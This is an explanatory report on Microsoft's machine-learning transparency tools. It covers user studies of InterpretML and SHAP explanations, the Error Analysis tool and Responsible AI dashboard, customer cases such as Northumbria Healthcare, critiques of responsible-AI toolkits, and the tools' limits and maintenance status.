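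The fourth experiment tested the overload theory directly. Without a warning, people who saw the weights valued the apartment at $1.43 million on average, and those who did not valued it at $1.32 million. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, both groups gave an average of $1.27 million. This supports the theory, though the researchers did not measure what people were looking at. It also suggests two easy remedies, flagging unusual cases and asking people for their own judgement first.

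The participants were laypeople using a linear regression, so the result may not carry over to a physician using an EBM. Transparency did help the researchers themselves, who used the visible weights to work out what kind of apartment the model would overprice. Unlike the participants, they had expertise, time and a particular fault to look for.

### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and rated the model as less ready. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but these links were weak (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In the 2024 experiment, however, experience did not stop people from settling for plausible wrong answers.

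In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore passenger records from the Titanic. They tested SHAP, not InterpretML. Afterwards, the 11 novices answered an average of 80.9% of ten questions correctly, and the 12 experts 74.2%. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small and scores within each had a standard deviation of about 17 points. "Expert" is also relative here, since all the participants were between 21 and 30 and the researchers sorted them mainly by a test of AI literacy.

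The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. Novices studied each plot closely and went back to it before answering. Experts examined one or two plots, skimmed the rest and relied on their own hypotheses. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two recognized that SHAP was exposing the problem. The novices' habits suit a test of how well people read plots, but novices also tended to treat SHAP's explanations as true, which led people to accept the spike at age 38.

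### Explanations for a particular person and purpose

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach took part in both the apartment experiments and the 2020 study of data scientists. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, a book chapter they had drafted by 2020, they argue more generally that a system is intelligible when people understand it well enough to achieve their goals. Designers should therefore begin by asking who needs to understand the system and why, then design an explanation for that purpose and run experiments to check that it works. By this standard, whether an EBM is intelligible depends on who is using it. The physician who corrected the sepsis model could use its curves, while most of the data scientists in the 2020 survey could not say what the score axis meant.

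A good explanation may reduce trust. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach give the example of a system that rated a schoolteacher very differently from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and an explanation that made this clear would have given the school a reason to doubt the rating. They want people to be able to understand datasets and performance measures as well as models. The census task supports this view, since a note that 38 stood for a missing age would have explained the spike immediately.

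The company adopted much of this view. In comments to NIST, the American standards agency, Microsoft (2020) recommended first asking who a system should be intelligible to and for what purpose. It promoted InterpretML and mentioned that its researchers were studying how data scientists use such tools. It left out the finding, which Kaur and colleagues had published six months earlier, that data scientists trusted the tools too much.

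Microsoft's *Advancing transparency* (2024), a later review of transparency research by researchers and engineers affiliated with Aether, warns that the mere presence of explanations can increase overreliance on AI. It also describes a study in which explanations by example matched people's own reasoning better than bar charts of feature importance, like those InterpretML and SHAP produce.

By then most of the research in the review concerned large language models such as GPT-4, which have no short list of named features to plot. Much of it aimed to help people check a model's output. In one study, an interface highlighted the parts of AI-written code that programmers would most likely need to change. The programmers finished their tasks faster and made better-targeted edits, although the highlighting did not explain how the model had produced the code. They still asked for explanations of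 why the model was uncertain.

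## Error Analysis and the Responsible AI dashboard from 2021

The people in these studies looked at explanations first and often missed problems. Error Analysis, which Microsoft released as open source in early 2021, lets users start from a model's known mistakes and look for the kinds of cases where they are most common. In December 2021, Microsoft combined it with tools for explanation, fairness and causal analysis in the Responsible AI dashboard.

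### The image-captioning study

Error Analysis grew out of Pandora, a set of methods that Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz applied to a system that captions photographs in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018). All three worked at Microsoft Research, and Horvitz had also co-founded Aether.

The captioning system had three parts. A detector listed words that seemed to fit the photo, a language model turned those words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the photo, and a third component picked the caption that matched the photo best. Online workers then judged whether the captions of 1,000 photos were good enough as descriptions for a visually impaired person, and they accepted 57.8%.

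Acceptance rates varied widely around that average. Nushi and colleagues sorted the photos into 30 clusters by the objects in them and published results for ten. Workers accepted all the captions in a cluster of vegetable photos and 80% in a baseball cluster, but only 45.5% in a cluster of men with phones, ties or hats. The clusters averaged only about 33 photos each, so some of this spread is probably due to chance.

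For each cluster, the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict whether workers would accept a caption. Each branch is a rule that a person can read. In kitchen photos, for example, captions often failed when someone was standing, apparently because people preferred a more specific activity such as cooking. Some of the detector's words also predicted failure. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the photos, although only 3.8% contained one.

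Using the objects and activities that workers had listed, the separate trees for each cluster of photos correctly predicted the workers' verdict for 75.6% of photos. A single tree for all the photos was right for 59.7%, hardly better than predicting success every time. Part of the improvement came from the clustering itself. The tree for train photos was right 77.5% of the time, but workers accepted 77.4% of those captions, so always predicting acceptance would have done almost as well. For snowboarding photos, the tree's accuracy was 95%, compared with 75% for always guessing the same verdict.

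### From research project to open-source release

Aether's part in Error Analysis is better documented than its part in InterpretML. Microsoft's *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities* (2021) describes a research project that Microsoft Research and Aether began in 2018. In 2019 the researchers worked with the company's Mixed Reality group to add the tool to Microsoft's internal AI infrastructure. A team in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building and running models, then prepared the public release.

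In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021), Besmira Nushi says that she, Ece Kamar and Horvitz led the research and a Mixed Reality team contributed several years of engineering. She thanks colleagues at Aether and Mixed Reality for their help and expertise. According to Microsoft's undated article *Responsible AI*, Aether had an "incubation team" that worked with Microsoft Research to turn research into tools. So Aether contributed to development, but the original study came from Microsoft Research and much of the engineering from product groups.

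Microsoft called Error Analysis "already an essential tool" in its own AI development when it released the software, but gave no figures for its use.

### The error tree and the heatmap

The released tool works on tables of data instead of photos and does not need online workers. It compares a model's predictions for a set of test cases with the correct answers, marks each prediction as right or wrong, and fits a decision tree to those marks. At each branch, the algorithm looks for the feature and cut-off that best separate the wrong predictions from the right ones. Each node of the tree is a cohort, a subgroup of cases defined by conditions on their features.

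Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* defines the two main numbers for each node. The error rate is the share of cases in the node's cohort that the model gets wrong. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in that cohort. A darker red means a higher error rate, a fuller node means higher coverage, and a thicker line leading to the node means more cases.

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 1,000 past applicants and finds 100 wrong predictions. The tree picks out 150 applicants under 25 with no credit history, and 60 of the errors are among them:

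error rate = 60 / 150 = 40%

error coverage = 60 / 100 = 60%

The other 850 applicants account for 40 errors, a rate of under 5%. Halving the errors in the young cohort would lower the overall error rate from 10% to 7%. A different node might contain five applicants, four of them wrongly predicted. Its error rate would be 80%, but its coverage would be only 4%, so correcting all four errors would barely change the overall error rate. The bank might still want to correct them if they did serious harm.

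The heatmap is for people who already suspect that certain features are linked to errors. They choose one or two features, such as age and education, and the tool divides the cases into a grid and colours each cell by its error rate. Unlike the heatmap, the tree can find combinations of features that nobody thought to check.

Nushi demonstrates both on the census income data. The model was wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for 96.77% of married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above $4,401. The model consisted of only three trees and probably missed most high earners, and people in this group were very likely to be high earners. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have about the same overall error rate. Nushi's own plot of the data supports this explanation, since it shows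 that most people with that much education earn more than $50,000, unlike the rest of the dataset.

Some cohorts in the tree will also look bad by luck, because the algorithm searches many possible splits for the worst groups. Their error rates will tend to fall on new cases. Correlated features are another problem, as they are in an EBM. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz noted in 2018 that a tree often leaves out a feature that resembles one it has already used. They suggested removing the feature already used and growing the tree again to see what else predicts failure.

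### One cohort in several tools

Once the bank finds a cohort with a 40% error rate, it knows where to look. To find out why the model fails there, data scientists used to have to move the data and the model by hand from one tool to the next. According to Microsoft, Azure customers asked for a single interface, and researchers and product staff met weekly for two to three months to design one. In the resulting dashboard, users save a cohort once and can open it in every other component.

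Microsoft built most of the components on existing packages. Besides Error Analysis and InterpretML, these packages include Fairlearn, which compares a model's behaviour across groups such as women and men; DiCE, which generates counterfactual examples; and EconML, which estimates causal effects from past data. A developer could use them to answer questions like these about the invented loan cohort.

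| Component | Package | A question about the young applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Data explorer | Part of the dashboard | Did the bank have too few of them in its data? |
| Explanation | InterpretML | Which features influence their predictions most? |
| Fairness | Fairlearn | Is the model wrong more often for the women among them? |
| Counterfactuals | DiCE | What small change would turn a predicted refusal into an approval? |
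| Causal analysis | EconML | How much would a smaller loan improve their actual chance of repaying? |

The dashboard accepts opaque models as well as readable ones, and its explanations of a model's overall behaviour are approximations, as Nushi notes.

Teams also need other software to fix the problems the dashboard reveals. Microsoft Research and Aether later added two tools for that purpose to the Responsible AI Toolbox, the open-source collection that includes the dashboard. The Mitigations Library helps fix faults in the data, such as too few examples of one cohort. The Tracker compares successive versions of a model cohort by cohort, so a team can see whether a fix for one group has made predictions worse for another.

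Azure can produce a scorecard for colleagues who don't use the dashboard. This PDF summarizes the data, the model's performance, its best and worst cohorts, its most important features, and the fairness and causal results. Minsoo Thigpen (2022), in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, recommends it for compliance reviews and for deciding whether a model is ready for use. The data scientist who sets up the scorecard chooses the targets and many of the cohorts, so a reviewer needs to check those choices. In Thigpen's sample file, "high" experience means more than 5 years and "low" means less than 6.5, so a programmer with six years of experience falls in both groups.

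### Changing a prediction and changing an outcome

Thigpen's example uses synthetic data about programmers. Each programmer has a past score from 0 to 10, and a model learns to predict it from features such as age, location, employer and coding style. Anyone with a predicted score of 7 or more gets access to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

The error tree shows the most mistakes among programmers who live in Antarctica, do not use C, PHP or Swift, and seldom contribute to projects on GitHub. The data explorer shows that programmers in Antarctica had mostly received low scores, as had those who indent with tabs instead of spaces. The explanation component ranks the choice between tabs and spaces as by far the most important feature.

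For one programmer with a low predicted score, the counterfactual component recommends switching from tabs to spaces. The change does raise the model's prediction, but it would not make anyone a better programmer, so the sensible response is to repair the model. Similarly, a counterfactual for the pneumonia model could lower a patient's predicted risk by adding asthma to the patient's record.

The causal component estimates what would change the real score. Thigpen reports that contributing to one more GitHub repository, or project, raises the score by 0.095 points on average, while another year of experience makes little difference. If the effect stayed constant, a programmer would need to contribute to about 21 more repositories to raise their score from 5 to 7.

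That figure depends on an assumption that the software cannot verify. EconML estimates the effect by comparing programmers who contributed to different numbers of repositories, adjusting for the other features in the table. If talented programmers contribute more and also earn higher scores, and the table has no measure of talent, the estimate will attribute some of the effect of talent to the repositories. The score is also a questionable target because somebody assigned it. If the original scorers were prejudiced against tabs, switching to spaces might raise a programmer's real score as well, without improving the code.

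Microsoft suggests passing counterfactuals on to customers, such as telling a loan applicant that they would have been approved with $10,000 more income and two fewer credit cards. This meets Hanna Wallach's demand for explanations that an applicant can use. The advice is useful only if the applicant can make these changes and the bank still uses the same model when they reapply.

### Two customers

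Microsoft's main example of the dashboard in use is a hospital group in north-east England. Mike Reed and Justin Green, two orthopaedic surgeons at Northumbria Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, built a model that estimates a patient's risk of complications after a hip or knee replacement. They wanted to give patients a more personal estimate than a general average, and to identify low-risk patients who could have surgery sooner at a smaller hospital. Microsoft's *Northumbria Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust adopts the Responsible AI philosophy* (2022) reports that the model had 220 inputs and that Microsoft advised the team on data science.

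Reed said the dashboard had helped him notice something unexpected. The model's most important features were, in order, age, high blood pressure and the number of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. Microsoft's *Two NHS surgeons are using Azure AI to spot patients* adds that the finding still needed validation by other methods and that the surgeons had used their tool in only "a small number of interactions" with patients. It credits the dashboard alone for the insight into how the model works, which is an exaggeration, since InterpretML and SHAP can both rank features without it.

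Northumbria Healthcare's *New AI project gets international attention* (2022) confirms that the surgeons worked with the dashboard, but the short notice refers readers to Microsoft for the full story. Reed and Green later founded a company, OPCI, to develop the model under the name OpenPredictor. Two Welsh health boards have tried it. Life Sciences Hub Wales reports encouraging initial findings and says the boards are still evaluating whether to adopt it, but its account of the pilot does not mention the dashboard.

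On the records of 445 past patients, a version of the model with 26 inputs rated 192 as moderate or high risk, and 26 of those (14%) had complications. Of the 253 patients it rated low risk, 11 (4%) did. On the smaller group that senior anaesthetists also assessed, the model and the doctors caught the same share of complications, 70%, so the model is about as good as current practice at this task. These figures don't show whether the dashboard improved the model, because there was no comparison with a version that the surgeons developed without the dashboard.

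The other named customer, Scandinavian Airlines, provides much weaker evidence because its head of artificial intelligence, Kamran Chohan, was expressing a hope about new software. He said in Microsoft's 2021 announcement that the airline needed models that worked equally well for all groups, and that Error Analysis "can potentially help us achieve just that". He also wanted to understand causality in the airline's models, which would have required more than Error Analysis.

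### Critics of responsible AI toolkits

There are few good independent tests of tools of this kind, so customer stories matter more than they otherwise would. The 2024 experiment with census data included the Toolbox's Explanation Dashboard, but not error trees or the passing of cohorts between components. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools and found that most evaluations concerned usability, meaning how easily people can work with a tool. Much less attention went to effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using a tool in a real setting and achieving its intended result. A test of Error Analysis's effectiveness would have to check whether teams that use it release models with fewer badly served cohorts than they otherwise would.

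Berman and colleagues acknowledge the objections to demanding such tests: developers have limited resources, a narrow focus on evaluation can discourage new ideas, and software may change during an experiment. They reply that schools also change, as pupils move between classes and governments revise policies, yet education researchers still run controlled trials. That seems a fair answer for a mature tool, but less so for an early prototype.

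A different criticism is that toolkits treat an organisational problem as a technical one. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics and found little guidance on dealing with power inside companies. An engineer can use an error tree to show that a model fails for young applicants but may still lack the authority to delay the launch. Michael Madaio, who co-wrote both papers, was at Microsoft Research when *Seeing Like a Toolkit* appeared.

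The best recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry. Five of its nine authors, including Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, work at Microsoft Research. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work too little priority, which supports the point about power. More than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too general for the work at hand. People also continue to misread and over-trust the results of interpretability tools. Only two of the 161 studies used a controlled experiment, so most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers.

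The same review contains the strongest defence of toolkits. Many practitioners had never heard of them before 2022, but studies since 2023 have found practitioners using them in daily work, adapting them to their own needs, and praising them because they don't have to write everything from scratch. Nushi similarly argues in Microsoft's article that data scientists could build many of these functions themselves, but that doing so for every project would take a lot of time. This is a good reason to provide the tools, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that saves its engineers time can still ignore what they find.

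To address the problem of generality, Deng and colleagues favour designing tools for a particular field or stage of development, together with the people who will use them. They found 19 studies that proposed similar approaches.

### Limits and current status

According to Microsoft, the Azure version handles only models that predict numbers or categories from tabular data, and only those built with scikit-learn or wrapped to behave the same way. The data can have at most 10,000 columns, and the dashboard displays at most 5,000 cases. In a sample of that size, a cohort that makes up 1% of the data has about 50 cases, so a measured error rate of 40% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The open-source Toolbox also has dashboards for images and text.

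Because of these limits, the tools do not cover the language models that many companies now build on. A customer commenting on Thigpen's announcement asked why Microsoft offered the tools in its machine-learning studio but not in its studio for OpenAI's models, where his team was working. Deng and colleagues report more broadly that chatbot developers want to test whole conversations but cannot do so with the standard fairness libraries.

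The dashboard became generally available in Azure on 10 November 2022, after a public preview that began in May. It is still in Microsoft's documentation, but the scorecard was still in preview according to the September 2025 version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI with Azure*. Microsoft scheduled several other preview features of Azure Machine Learning, but not the scorecard, for retirement on 31 March 2026. Microsoft ended support for version 1 of the service's development kit on 30 June 2026, as Board's *Azure ML* notes, but the dashboard uses version 2.

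In March 2025 Microsoft removed a related feature, the explanations tab for models made with AutoML, a service that chooses and tunes a model automatically. In Smith's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025), a user asked where the charts had gone, and a Microsoft moderator told him to switch to the Responsible AI dashboard. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the dashboard does not support AutoML models.

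Work on the open-source version has nearly stopped. Snyk, a software security company, dates version 0.36.0 of the dashboard's main package to 8 July 2024. That was still the latest version in May 2026, when depscope's *raiwidgets* counted about 1,700 downloads a week. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, a listing from December 2025, dates the last code change to 7 February 2025 and counts 93 open issues. InterpretML, by contrast, had a new release in March 2026.
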